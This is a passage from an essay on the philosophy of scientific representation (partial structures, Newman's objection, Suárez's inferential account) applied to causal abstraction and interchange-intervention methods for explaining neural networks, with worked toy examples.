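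They then place London's model in a chain, with the measurements below it, the theory of Bose–Einstein statistics above it, and group theory at the top. Physicists took from group theory only the parts that deal with swapping identical particles. Partial homomorphisms are supposed to connect each level with the next. London called his account rough and preliminary. In 1953 Richard Feynman kept the part about identical particles, put the forces between atoms back in, and showed that the transition would still occur. On the partial-structures account, Feynman held *R*₁ fixed and settled some of what London had left open.

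This is persuasive as history. London's model would have failed a requirement of isomorphism at once, and the three lists fairly describe what he knew and what he had yet to find out. It is much less clear that the case involves partial homomorphisms, because Bueno and colleagues never list the objects in any of the four structures or say which object maps to which. Lutz objects that all the supposed applications of partial structures depend on loose paraphrase, especially on an ambiguity in the word "relation".

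In the definition of a partial homomorphism, *R*₂ lists the pairs for which a relation fails within one structure, and the map must send them to pairs for which it fails in the other. The case study instead uses *R*₂ to list the ways in which the gas and the liquid differ. The two uses conflict when we consider the forces between atoms. Atoms attract each other in helium but not in an ideal gas, so under the definition a pair of atoms would be in *R*₂ for the gas and in *R*′₁ for the liquid. No partial homomorphism can connect such pairs. In a 2021 paper, French suggests letting only some of the relations in one structure correspond to relations in the other, which would allow us to drop attraction from the comparison. But unless we have an independent reason for what we drop, such a map is very easy to find, because we can ignore any relation it fails to preserve.

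### Models that distort

London knew about the forces between atoms but described a liquid without them. Christopher Pincock argued in 2005 that partial structures cannot deal properly with idealizations like this, where scientists knowingly use a model that doesn't match its target.

Pincock's example is a pendulum. Textbooks ignore friction and air resistance, so their pendulum swings forever, and a graph of its position against its velocity is a closed ellipse. A real pendulum loses energy, and its graph spirals in towards the point of rest. The ellipse and the spiral are not isomorphic. A defender of partial structures can allow for some error by widening the ellipse into a tube and claiming that the tube and the real path are partially isomorphic. But somebody could produce the same tube from different mathematics, by steps with no physical motivation. Any map that connects the first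 tube to the real path also connects the second. Physicists would accept one of these models and reject the other, and partial isomorphism cannot explain why.

French first replies that the idealization about air resistance goes into *R*₂, because the model treats air resistance as absent. The bob is still in the model and still represents the real bob, so the model can explain how the bob moves. French also replies that we should regard the whole model "as if" it were true, and thinks that quasi-truth provides the formal backing for this.

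I doubt that it does.

If the partial structure records what physicists know about a real pendulum, it includes air resistance. Every completion must then include it too, so "there is no air resistance" is quasi-false. If the structure instead records the model's assumptions, the sentence is true in every completion, but that is a fact about the model, not the pendulum. Quasi-truth suits questions that are still open, and physicists already know that air resistance acts on a real pendulum.

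The same problem affects French's treatment of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling imagined people on a chessboard who move unless at least 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind, and found that even this mild preference produces sharply divided neighbourhoods. The philosopher Michael Weisberg objected that the explanation depends on the unrealistic preferences, so they can't go into *R*₂ with the things that fail to match. French agrees and puts them in *R*₁, since they hold within the model's fiction. But *R*₁ was supposed to contain what we know about the target. If it can also contain what we have assumed, a long *R*₁ is no longer evidence that we understand the target.

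In his other reply, which answers Pincock's main point, French argues that we shouldn't expect any formal framework to rank idealizations. Physicists ignore air resistance because experiments show that it makes little difference in most situations, and because the equations are easier to solve without it. Reasons like these lie outside the model, so we shouldn't expect the map to contain them. French regards partial structures as a tool philosophers use to describe science, and denies that theories literally are such structures.

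In 2002, Otávio Bueno, French and Ladyman had already given a similar answer to a related worry, that there are too many maps between structures. Any two structures with equally many objects have one-to-one maps between them, and there are even more partial isomorphisms than full ones, so loosening the definition seems to make the problem worse. They reply that whether a map is appropriate is a "pragmatic" matter, which depends on people's aims and expectations. They mention some guidelines scientists follow, such as preferring simple theories and requiring a new theory to recover the old one's successes, but decline to argue for any particular set.

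These replies defend partial structures as a way of keeping records, since a definition of structure need not also tell physicists when to ignore friction. But they include the concession that matters most for neural networks, which is that a partial homomorphism does not by itself distinguish a good explanation from one rigged to fit. An appeal to purpose can fill the gap only if the purpose is definite enough to rule some maps out. "Understanding the network" is too vague to do that. "Predicting the results of interventions nobody has run yet" is much better, because two diagrams that agree on every settled pair may still disagree about an open one, which the researcher can test.

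## Why a homomorphism is a weak condition, and whether it is a necessary one

Defenders of partial structures let scientists' purposes decide which of the available maps is appropriate. The philosopher Mauricio Suárez thinks purposes matter earlier, because a model isn't about anything until somebody uses it. *Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism* (Suárez, 2003) opposes every theory that reduces representation to facts about the model and its target alone. Suárez accepts that scientists often use an isomorphism to reason from a model to its target, but he denies that the isomorphism makes the model represent that target.

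### Direction, targets and mistakes

Isomorphism and representation have different logical properties. Everything is isomorphic to itself, but few things represent themselves. If A is isomorphic to B and B is isomorphic to C, then A is isomorphic to C, but representation need not carry over in this way. In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez gives the example of an engineer's diagram of the Forth Rail Bridge. The diagram represents the bridge, and the bridge is an emblem of Edinburgh, but the diagram doesn't represent Edinburgh.

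Switching to homomorphisms only partly solves this. The map that counts how many of two switches are on sends both 01 and 10 to 1, so it has no inverse. But a different homomorphism sends 0 to 00, 1 to 01 and 2 to 11. Each structure therefore maps to the other, even though we would use the counts to summarize the settings and not the other way around. Every structure also has a homomorphism to itself, which maps each object to itself.

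A structure also usually fits more targets than anyone has in mind. Gravity, the attraction between electric charges and the brightness of a lamp all weaken with the square of the distance. Mathematicians studied curved geometries long before Einstein used them to describe spacetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if sharing a structure were enough for representation, we would have to conclude that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann discovered general relativity.

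Suárez thinks that what a thing represents depends on how people use it. A spiral staircase can stand for a spring or for a molecule of DNA. Steven French tested this idea in 2003 by imagining that wind and waves happen to carve the equations of special relativity into a beach. His intuition was that the grooves would represent relativistic phenomena without anyone intending it. Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, replies that we have this intuition only because we already use marks of that shape to represent those phenomena.

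Researchers who explain a neural network normally say which network they mean, so they rarely have trouble with direction or the choice of target. Mistaken models are a more serious problem. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom was wrong, but it was still a model of the atom. If a model represents only what it is isomorphic to, a wrong model doesn't represent its target, and so cannot be wrong about it.

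The same thing can happen with a network. One of the two toy networks for the switch task has a hidden layer that doesn't count switches, so a researcher who explains it with the switch-counting recipe is wrong about that network. To be wrong about the network, the explanation must be about it, even though the network doesn't map onto the recipe. So the lack of a map can show that an explanation is wrong, but not that it is about something else.

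### Newman's objection

Even if we have settled what a model is about, a structure-preserving map may give us almost no information about that target. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued that this is the case if we may choose the target's relations freely. He was answering Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that we can know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions.

Suppose we have the four switch settings, with an arrow from one to another wherever turning on one switch changes the first into the second. We also have a drawer that contains a spoon, a cork, a key and a candle.

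1. Pair the objects with the settings in any way at all, such as spoon with 00, cork with 01, key with 10 and candle with 11.
2. Since a relation is just a list of pairs, write down a list that copies the arrows: spoon→cork, spoon→key, cork→candle and key→candle.
3. The pairing is now an isomorphism, because we built the relation to make it one.

The drawer therefore has the structure of the switches. So does any other collection of four things, because none of the steps depended on what was in the drawer. In general, for any map *f* from the target's objects to the structure's objects, we can define

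*R*(*a*, *b*) holds if and only if *R*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds.

If the drawer contains more than four objects, we can let several of them share a setting and use the same definition. The resulting homomorphism both preserves and reflects the arrows, so Suppes's stronger definition, which excluded a constant map from unequal rods, doesn't exclude it. Such a map is unavailable only when the drawer has fewer than four objects, so its existence shows only that the target has enough members.

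The argument no longer works if we fix in advance which relation on the target counts. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations among them. Only 12 of these have the same structure as the switch arrows. Newman's construction always succeeds because we are free to pick one of the 12.

Suppose we have to use "is lighter than" instead, and the four objects all have different weights. This relation holds for six pairs rather than four, so no pairing of the objects with the settings is an isomorphism. There isn't even a homomorphism from the drawer to the settings. The lightest object is lighter than the second and the third, and the second is lighter than the third. A homomorphism would have to match each of these three comparisons with an arrow, but the switch structure has no arrow that skips a step, since no single switch takes 00 to 11.

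Fixing a relation doesn't require finding the one true description of the target. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen stresses that describing anything as a structure involves choosing objects and relations for some purpose. When we simply wrote down the four pairs, we left nothing to find out. If we choose "is lighter than" instead, we have to weigh the objects to find out which pairs belong on the list. Likewise, a researcher can choose to study the relation "directly affects" in a network, but must run interventions to find out where it holds.

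The choice of objects needs similar care, because Hilary Putnam later argued that if physical states can be grouped freely, ordinary things carry out every computation of a simple kind.

### Is a homomorphism at least necessary?

The disagreement is about whether a shared structure is necessary for representation. Chakravartty finds it puzzling that critics work so hard to show that it isn't sufficient, because hardly anyone has said that it is.

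In *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, Bartels (2006) separates what a model could represent from what it does represent. The model's content is every structure that maps onto it homomorphically. A "representational mechanism" selects its target, and this mechanism may be a person's intention or a causal process, such as the one that produces a photograph. The model is correct if its target is part of its content and wrong otherwise.

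This account explains well why the recipe is mistaken. The recipe's content is the set of networks whose hidden layers count switches, and its target is the network the researcher had in mind. The recipe is wrong because the target isn't in that set.

Pero and Suárez reply that a model can represent something without a homomorphism if a mechanism can select a target outside the content. They also point out that some mistakes occur inside the content. Suppose two networks both count switches, and somebody mistakes an explanation of one for an explanation of the other. The explanation fits both, so we cannot find the mistake by comparing structures.

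Both points are right, but neither counts against Bartels's useful claim that homomorphism is necessary for *correct* representation. Pero and Suárez themselves quote a passage in which Bartels says this.

In *Bas van Fraassen on Success and Adequacy in Representing and Modelling*, Michel Ghins defends the stronger claim that picking out a target is only denotation, and that representing it also takes a code. For example, "czmfdq" stands for "danger" if each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, and for "change" under a different code. Both are possible because all three strings consist of six different letters. But no code that always writes a letter the same way could turn "banana" into "czmfdq", because the three *a*'s would have to become three different letters. So even if we can choose any such code, the pattern of repeated letters limits what the string can stand for.

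Ghins holds that the user of a scientific model selects some features of the target and some of the model, and sets up a homomorphism between the two selections. Each relation in the model must come from at least one in the target. The user may attribute features to the target that it doesn't have. Someone who draws a round top on a desk that doesn't have one has misrepresented the desk but has still drawn that desk.

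This condition is very easy to meet if wrong attributions are allowed, because users can then attribute the model's own structure to the target, and a homomorphism will always exist. If the attributed structure has to be real, wrong models stop being representations, which was Suárez's original complaint. The homomorphism is therefore necessary either for thinking of the target in a certain way or for being right about it. The second matters when judging whether an explanation of a network is correct. Ghins also holds that successful representation depends on true statements about the target. In Ghins's example, a model that orders the planets by orbital period relies on the fact that Venus takes less time to go round the sun (224.7 days) than Mars (686.98 days).

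Chakravartty thinks the two camps are answering different questions. "Informational" accounts, such as Bartels's, describe what in a model carries knowledge of the target. "Functional" accounts, such as Suárez's, describe what people do with the model. Chakravartty compares these to two ways of describing an object's mass, either as a number of units or by how the object accelerates under a force.

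Part of the dispute may also be about words. We could refuse to call models of the ether "representations", because there is no ether, or we could call them failed representations. Chakravartty sees no fact that would decide between the two options.

Chakravartty still defends similarity as necessary, at least for success. People draw correct conclusions about targets from models, which would be a miracle if the models and targets had nothing relevant in common. Strict maps such as isomorphisms are harder to defend, because scientists idealize so much. Chakravartty answers that we should treat claims about such maps as approximations, much as scientific realists call our best theories true while admitting that most are not exactly true.

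The argument from miracles is good, but it does not establish that a model's inner workings match its target's. Chakravartty allows that a model can be useful even if its internal features resemble the target's little or not at all, as long as certain values agree. A list of a network's inputs and outputs is a model of this kind. So successful prediction requires some preserved relation, but not necessarily one among the network's internal states.

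### What a map can leave out or add

Pero and Suárez test homomorphisms against three ways models can be inaccurate, taking their examples from the billiard-ball model of a gas. Below, *R* is a relation in the target, *R*′ is its counterpart in the model, and *f* maps the target to the model.

| Inaccuracy | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | *R*(*a*, *b*) holds but *R*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) fails | A gas expands freely, and nothing in the balls' collisions corresponds to this |
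| Pretence | *R*(*a*, *b*) fails but *R*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds | Balls are hard and shiny, and molecules are neither |
| Simulation | abstraction in one relation and pretence in another, for the same objects | The model makes viscosity depend on the container instead of on density and temperature |

(The formulas are for relations between two objects. A property such as hardness works the same way with one.)

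Abstraction is exactly what preserving a relation forbids, and pretence is exactly what reflecting it forbids. A homomorphism therefore permits pretence but not abstraction, and an isomorphism permits neither. Pero and Suárez conclude that even a homomorphism is too strict, since most if not all models leave something out. (Their summary lists one weakened isomorphism as allowing abstraction. But that map still has to preserve relations, so their own proof rules this out.)

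This proof assumes that every relation in the target structure has a counterpart in the model. A defender of homomorphisms can respond by leaving free expansion out of the structure that describes the gas, as Ghins's talk of selecting features suggests. Preservation then doesn't fail, but we can no longer use the map to conclude anything about free expansion.

Leaving a property out of the comparison is reasonable when the model ignores it. But the model implies something definite and false about viscosity, so leaving viscosity out hides an error. The frictionless pendulum that Pincock used against partial structures raises a similar difficulty.

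With a neural network, a researcher can sometimes handle small discrepancies by choosing a coarser relation. Suppose component A affects the output mainly through component C, but also has a tiny direct effect. A diagram without an arrow from A to the output doesn't preserve the relation "directly affects", but it may still preserve "directly changes the output by more than 1%". If so, the diagram is exactly right about the coarser relation, instead of roughly right about the finer one. This is a sensible way to make Chakravartty's talk of approximation precise, provided the researcher chooses the 1% before seeing the results. Raising the threshold until the diagram fits would repeat what we did with the drawer.

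### Inference and use

Suárez's own account does without structure. It states two necessary conditions for a source A to represent a target B:

- A's "representational force" points to B, meaning that, given how people use A, it leads a competent and informed user to think of B.
- A allows such users to draw specific inferences about B.

Suárez doesn't look for anything deeper, and compares this to "deflationary" theories of truth, which hold that there is little to say about what truth is. The word "specific" excludes arbitrary signs. People could agree to let the diagram of the bridge stand for Edinburgh, but they couldn't learn anything about the city by studying the diagram. Something can still be a model even if the conclusions people draw from it are false.

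Critics usually complain that this account leaves the inferences unexplained. Contessa says it remains mysterious how users arrive at them, and Ducheyne (2012), in *Scientific Representations as Limiting Cases*, also judges the account unsatisfactory.

One of Suárez's examples suggests that structure can supply part of the explanation. Two pens stand for ships, and the sheet of paper beneath them stands for the sea. By moving the pens, we can infer that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. If the paper instead stands for the ships and the pens for the sea, we can no longer infer that the ships may collide, and Suárez says that this arrangement is less informative. A difference in structure explains this, because a collision takes two ships and a single sheet of paper now stands for both.

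So people can have a model of something without a homomorphism, but shared structure often explains why the conclusions they draw from the model are true. Pero and Suárez accept much of this. They deny that structural maps constitute representation, but allow that we may need them to assess a model's accuracy.

Van Fraassen moved in the same direction. He was an early proponent of the structural approach in 1980, but by 2008 he held that things represent only insofar as people have "used, made, or taken" them to represent something in a particular way. One of his examples is a caricature of Margaret Thatcher as draconian. How people use the drawing determines that it is of Thatcher and that it shows her as draconian, but not whether she was. Similarly, a researcher can use a recipe to represent a network as counting switches, but that doesn't settle whether the network counts them.

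### Four tests of informativeness

Use settles what an explanation is about, and a homomorphism can help to show that the explanation is right, but only if the map is informative. The following four tests are a synthesis of the arguments above. None of these philosophers proposes them as a set. A map from a network to a simpler structure is informative to the extent that

1. the researcher fixed the relations beforehand;
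2. the distinctions that matter survive the map;
3. something other than the desired result constrains the map; and
4. the map yields new conclusions that could prove false.

Fixing the relations answers Newman's objection. This requires a procedure for finding out where a relation holds, such as weighing or intervening, and not just a list of pairs. It also requires researchers to report how many relations they tried. A random relation among four objects has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of having the same structure as the switch arrows, so someone who tries 10,000 random relations should expect to find about two that do.

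Every useful simplification merges some things, and which distinctions matter depends on the question. The odd-or-even map sends both "both off" and "both on" to "even". This is harmless if we want to predict whether the toy network will output 0 or 1, but it is a serious fault if we want to know whether the hidden layer counts switches, because counting distinguishes the two cases. To apply this test, we need to know what question the researcher was asking before finding the map, since a later question could be chosen to fit it.

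Even when the relations are fixed, a researcher may have many maps to choose from. The string "czmfdq" works as a warning only if the sender and the receiver agreed on the code beforehand. Someone who picks the code afterwards could read the string as "danger" or "change". Similarly, there are 81 ways to assign four components of a network to the three boxes of a diagram, and a researcher who tries them all on several diagrams may well find a fit by luck. A fit is better evidence if the researcher had independent grounds for the assignment, or chose it using some of the inputs and then checked it on others.

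The last test excludes conclusions that the researcher stipulated. We can infer from the isomorphism between the drawer and the switches that the cork bears our relation to the candle, but only because we wrote that pair on the list. When a carpenter adds up measurements to predict how far some planks will reach, the prediction passes the test, because laying the planks end to end could prove it wrong. The three-box diagram of the four-component network also passes, because it implies that component B affects component C, and interventions could refute that.

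## Causal abstraction as a structure-preserving map

An explanation of a neural network is more trustworthy if it correctly predicts the effects of changing the network. Causal abstraction makes this a requirement on the map from the network to a simpler model. Changing part of the network must have the same effect, once translated by the map, as changing the corresponding part of the simpler model. Researchers have used the idea to study weather patterns, brains and epidemics. Atticus Geiger and co-authors have developed it for neural networks, which suit it unusually well because a researcher can set any activation to any value.

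### Interventions and their results

A causal model is a set of variables. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. The toy network that counts switches is a causal model. Its variables are the two switches, the two hidden units and the output, and one of its mechanisms is *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). The switch-counting recipe is a causal model too, with a variable "count" between the switches and the answer. To run either model, we start from the inputs and compute the other variables in turn.

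A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants. When both switches are off, the network's hidden activations and output are all 0. If we set the hidden activations to 1 and 0 and let the rest of the computation run, the output becomes 1. Supplying an input is also a hard intervention, because it fixes the input variables.

Call the detailed model *L* and the simpler one *H*. *L*ᵢ is the detailed model after an intervention *i*, and Run(*L*ᵢ) is the list of values that all its variables then take. To compare the models we need two maps: τ translates the values of *L*'s variables into values of *H*'s variables, and ω translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if

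τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, adapt this definition from earlier work by Paul Rubenstein and others. In the toy case, ω translates "switches off, hidden activations 1 and 0" into "switches off, count 1". The network then outputs 1 and the recipe gives "yes", so the two agree.

The equation has the same form as *f*(*o*(*a*)) = *o*′(*f*(*a*)), the condition for preserving an operation. Here the operation is running the model, which takes an intervention and returns a list of values. The pair of maps is therefore a homomorphism whose objects are interventions and lists of values, and it preserves the relation "intervention *i* results in values *v*".

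It need not reflect that relation, because τ may translate several lists of values into the same one, and only one of those lists results from *i*. But the definition requires ω to reach every intervention on *H*, so every result in the simple model comes from at least one result in the network. That makes the map a "strong" homomorphism in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' sense. The definition also requires τ to reach every combination of values in *H*, which excludes the constant maps that caused trouble in measurement, because a constant map cannot reach both values of a yes-or-no variable.

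Newman's trick with the drawer is harder to repeat with causal abstraction, because the network, not the researcher, determines which values result from each intervention. Researchers do still choose which interventions to allow and how to translate them.

Most of what the map discards is information about which units are connected. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that a network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer can have an abstraction with very few arrows. One unit may directly affect another even though the corresponding variables have no arrow between them, provided the effect disappears when we translate the activations into values of those variables. Causal abstraction preserves the results of interventions on whole groups of units, but it does not in general preserve "directly affects", the relation we used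 for the four-component network.

### A network built to compare pairs

To construct τ and ω, we usually assign each variable of the algorithm its own non-overlapping group of network units and ignore any remaining units. For each variable, we then choose a map from its group's activations to the variable's values. These choices determine both τ and ω. If the algorithm is an exact transformation of the network under this τ and ω, it is a constructive abstraction of the network.

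The standard example is a task that psychologists call hierarchical equality. It presents two pairs of things and asks whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two circles and two stars get "yes", and so do a circle with a square and a star with a moon, but two circles and a star with a moon get "no". Humans and chimpanzees can do this, and other primates have not shown that they can. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

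- *B*₁: are the first two equal?
- *B*₂: are the last two equal?
- *C*: do *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm on four inputs that are each 0 or 1:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)
*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)
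*k*₁ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), *k*₂ = max(0, *h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)
*k*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂, *k*₄ = *h*₃ + *h*₄
*y* = max(0, *k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99(*k*₃ + *k*₄))

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". The first line gives the hidden layer of the toy network that solved the switch task without counting.

Let *a* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| and *b* = |*x*₃ − *x*₄|, so each is 0 for an equal pair and 1 for an unequal one. Then *h*₁ + *h*₂ = *a*, *h*₃ + *h*₄ = *b*, and *k*₁ + *k*₂ = |*a* − *b*|. The whole network therefore computes |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*), or 0 if that is negative.

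| Example input | *a* | *b* | \|*a* − *b*\| − 0.99(*a* + *b*) | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

(Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as +0.99. The formula in the paper by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues has a minus sign, and the network needs it. With plus signs, the input 1, 0, 1, 0 would give 1.98, which means "no".)

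With inputs of 0 and 1, |*a* − *b*| would be enough. The subtraction matters in the larger network that this one simplifies, where each input is a shape represented by a pair of arbitrary numbers. In that network, the distance between the pentagon and the square (*a*) is about 1.58, and the distance between the pentagon and the triangle (*b*) is about 1.30. Both pairs are unequal, so the answer should be "yes", but |*a* − *b*| is 0.28 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.99 times the sum of the distances, 2.88, brings the total well below zero.

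To map the small network onto the algorithm, we assign *h*₁ and *h*₂ to *B*₁, and read them as "same" if they are equal and "different" otherwise. We treat *h*₃, *h*₄ and *B*₂ the same way, assign *y* to *C*, and ignore the four *k* units. For every pair of activations that an input can produce, *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 0 when we read the pair as "same" and 1 when we read it as "different". The table therefore also covers cases where we set the hidden units by hand, and the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

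Geiger and colleagues prove that every such map combines at most three operations: ignoring variables, grouping variables, and merging values. Here we ignored the *k* units, grouped *h*₁ with *h*₂, and merged the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different". After merging them, we can no longer tell which of the two inputs was larger. Leaving out such detail can improve an explanation. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a bird trained to peck at anything red. If we explain a peck by saying that the target was crimson, we wrongly suggest that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet one.

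The phrase "that an input can produce" is essential. Suppose we set *h*₁ and *h*₂ both to 1, which no input does, and leave the last two inputs equal. We would read the two units as "same", so the algorithm would give "yes". But the network computes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no". The abstraction holds only if we leave such activations without a reading, as the definition allows. This restriction is easy to defend because the network and its inputs determine which activations can arise, but it limits the explanation to those inputs. If we feed the network 1000, 0, 1, 0, both pairs are unequal, so the algorithm gives "yes", but the network outputs 8.01, which means "no".

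### Swapping activations between runs

An interchange intervention copies activations from another run, which is a convenient way to stay within the activations that inputs can produce. A researcher runs the network on a "source" input, records the activations of one group of units, and puts them into a run on a different "base" input. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

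Take 1, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 1, 1, 0, 1 as the source.

1. On the base, the *h* units are 1, 0, 0, 0 and *y* is 0.01, so the answer is "no".
2. On the source, they are 0, 0, 0, 1 and *y* is again 0.01, so the answer is again "no".
3. We run the base again, but with *h*₁ and *h*₂ set to the source's values, 0 and 0. All four *h* units are now 0, so *y* is 0 and the answer is "yes".
4. In the algorithm, the swap changes *B*₁ from "different" to "same". *B*₂ is already "same", so the algorithm also gives "yes".

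Neither input produces "yes" by itself, so the network cannot have got this answer by repeating its answer to the source.

Some swaps can't distinguish between two hypotheses. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues introduce the method with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first adds *x* and *y* and stores the sum in a certain location. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, swapping the contents of that location should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But if the location actually held *y* + *z*, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. A source of 4, 5, 7 would separate the two hypotheses, because the first predicts 12 and the second 13. The paper's full test rules out the second hypothesis because it requires the output to match the first hypothesis's prediction for all one million pairs of inputs.

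In a trained network, researchers don't know in advance which activations represent "same". Geiger and colleagues describe a method in which researchers run the network and the algorithm on the same input, then label each group's activations with the value of the corresponding variable in the algorithm. This guarantees that the labels fit ordinary runs, so that fit is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

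The hypothesis can still fail in two ways. The same activations may need two different labels, as happens if we try to read a count from the toy network that doesn't count. Or the labels may be consistent, but a swap produces an output that doesn't match the algorithm's.

The 2021 paper also applies the method to networks that judge the logical relation between two sentences. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped algorithm can solve these problems by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the hardest test problems right, and one with an older design, an LSTM, got 46%. The researchers searched both networks for locations that might hold the algorithm's intermediate results. They found that the BERT network matched parts of the algorithm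 and that the LSTM showed no such structure. Both networks were trained to predict the relations between matching phrases as well as between whole sentences, so it is less surprising that BERT computed some of these relations. But the LSTM's failure shows that this training did not guarantee that a network would compute them.

### What an imperfect score means

Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Even a perfect IIA is a slightly weaker condition than an exact transformation, because IIA compares only outputs, while an exact transformation also requires the intermediate variables to match.

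To interpret a lower score, we need to know what a useless location would score. Suppose a network does hierarchical equality perfectly, and we assign *B*₁ to a unit that has no effect on the output. Swapping this unit's activation never changes the network's answer. The algorithm predicts a change only when *B*₁ differs between the base and the source, which happens half the time if the inputs are random 0s and 1s. The useless unit therefore scores 50%. If the first two inputs were equal nine times out of ten, it would score 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. So a score of 82% can be decent evidence or none, depending on how the researcher chose the inputs.

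The score also doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose two networks both score 95%. The first occasionally departs from our explanation on all sorts of inputs, while the second always departs from it when the first two inputs are 0 and 1. We could repair our explanation of the second network by adding an exception, but that wouldn't work for the first. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of many possible measures, which differ in how they compare the results, how often they include each intervention, and whether they report the average or something else. Sander Beckers and others have proposed reporting the largest error, which makes sense when a single failure would do serious harm.

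It can even be unclear whether a failure counts against the algorithm or the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that fits the three-step algorithm except that it treats one particular unequal pair as equal, and so gives a wrong answer. Under the strict definition, the network implements only an amended algorithm that includes the exception, and it follows that algorithm without a mistake. This differs from the natural description, which is that the network follows the original algorithm but misrepresents the pair.

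Suárez's problem about wrong models arises here for internal representations too. If a representation has to match perfectly, it can never be wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the original algorithm may still be the better explanation, for example because it is simpler, or because a larger system around the network treats the answer as an error and corrects it. IIA scores cannot show which explanation is better, because the amended algorithm will always score at least as well.

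### Changing coordinates first

Trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many units, so no grouping of units may work. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reports whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

*y*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂
*y*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The output unit undoes the rotation, adds up the two inputs, and reports 1 if the total is 2.

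Suppose the base is 0, 1 and we want to swap in the first input from the source 1, 1. The output should change from 0 to 1. But each hidden unit mixes both inputs, so if we swap only *y*₁, the hidden activations become 1.28 and 0.94, and the output unit receives a total of about 2.2 instead of 2 and outputs 0. If we instead rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate, and rotate the result forward, the output is 1.

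A translation is an invertible change of variables like this one, so it loses no information. Interpretability researchers also call a translation of a network's activations an alignment map. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no grouping of units made the three-step algorithm fit a network trained on hierarchical equality, but that rotating a hidden layer did. Researchers found the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search.

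Setting one of the new variables is no longer a hard intervention on the original units, because the change to each unit depends on the value it would otherwise have had. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore allow a wider range of operations on mechanisms, which they call "interventionals", as long as they satisfy two laws. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice must give the same result as the second setting alone. For example, "make the tens digit 3" and "make the units digit 5" satisfy both laws, even though they change the same number. "Flip this 0 or 1" breaks the second law, because flipping twice does not give the same result as flipping once.

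The paper then proves that any collection of operations generated under these two laws is isomorphic to the hard interventions on some set of variables, a result it calls a representation theorem. This is the kind of theorem Suppes valued, because we already understand what it means to set separate variables. But the theorem covers only how the operations combine, and a single operation can still be very complicated.

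Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of how complicated. Imagine a circuit with two intermediate variables. *D*₁ records whether the first two inputs are equal, and no other variable depends on it. *D*₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies *D*₂. The circuit never compares the last two inputs separately. Now define new variables:

*B*₁ = *D*₁
*B*₂ = 1 if *D*₁ = *D*₂, and 0 otherwise.

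This change turns the circuit into the three-step algorithm. It is invertible because *D*₂ records whether the two comparisons agree, which lets us recover the second comparison from *D*₂ and the first.

To set *B*₁ to "same" in this circuit, we have to set *D*₁ to "same" and replace the mechanism of *D*₂ with one that compares only the last two inputs. The result then matches the algorithm's prediction, as the definition requires. But the circuit now compares the last two inputs because we installed a mechanism that does so, which makes the match much weaker evidence about how the original circuit worked than if we had just copied two activations from one run to another.

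### Which maps count, according to category theory

Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, has a standard notion of a structure-preserving map between two systems of processes, called a natural transformation. For every process, carrying it out and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then carrying out the corresponding process. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) both define causal abstractions as natural transformations. This definition gives the requirement on exact transformations a general form and helps show which maps can meet it.

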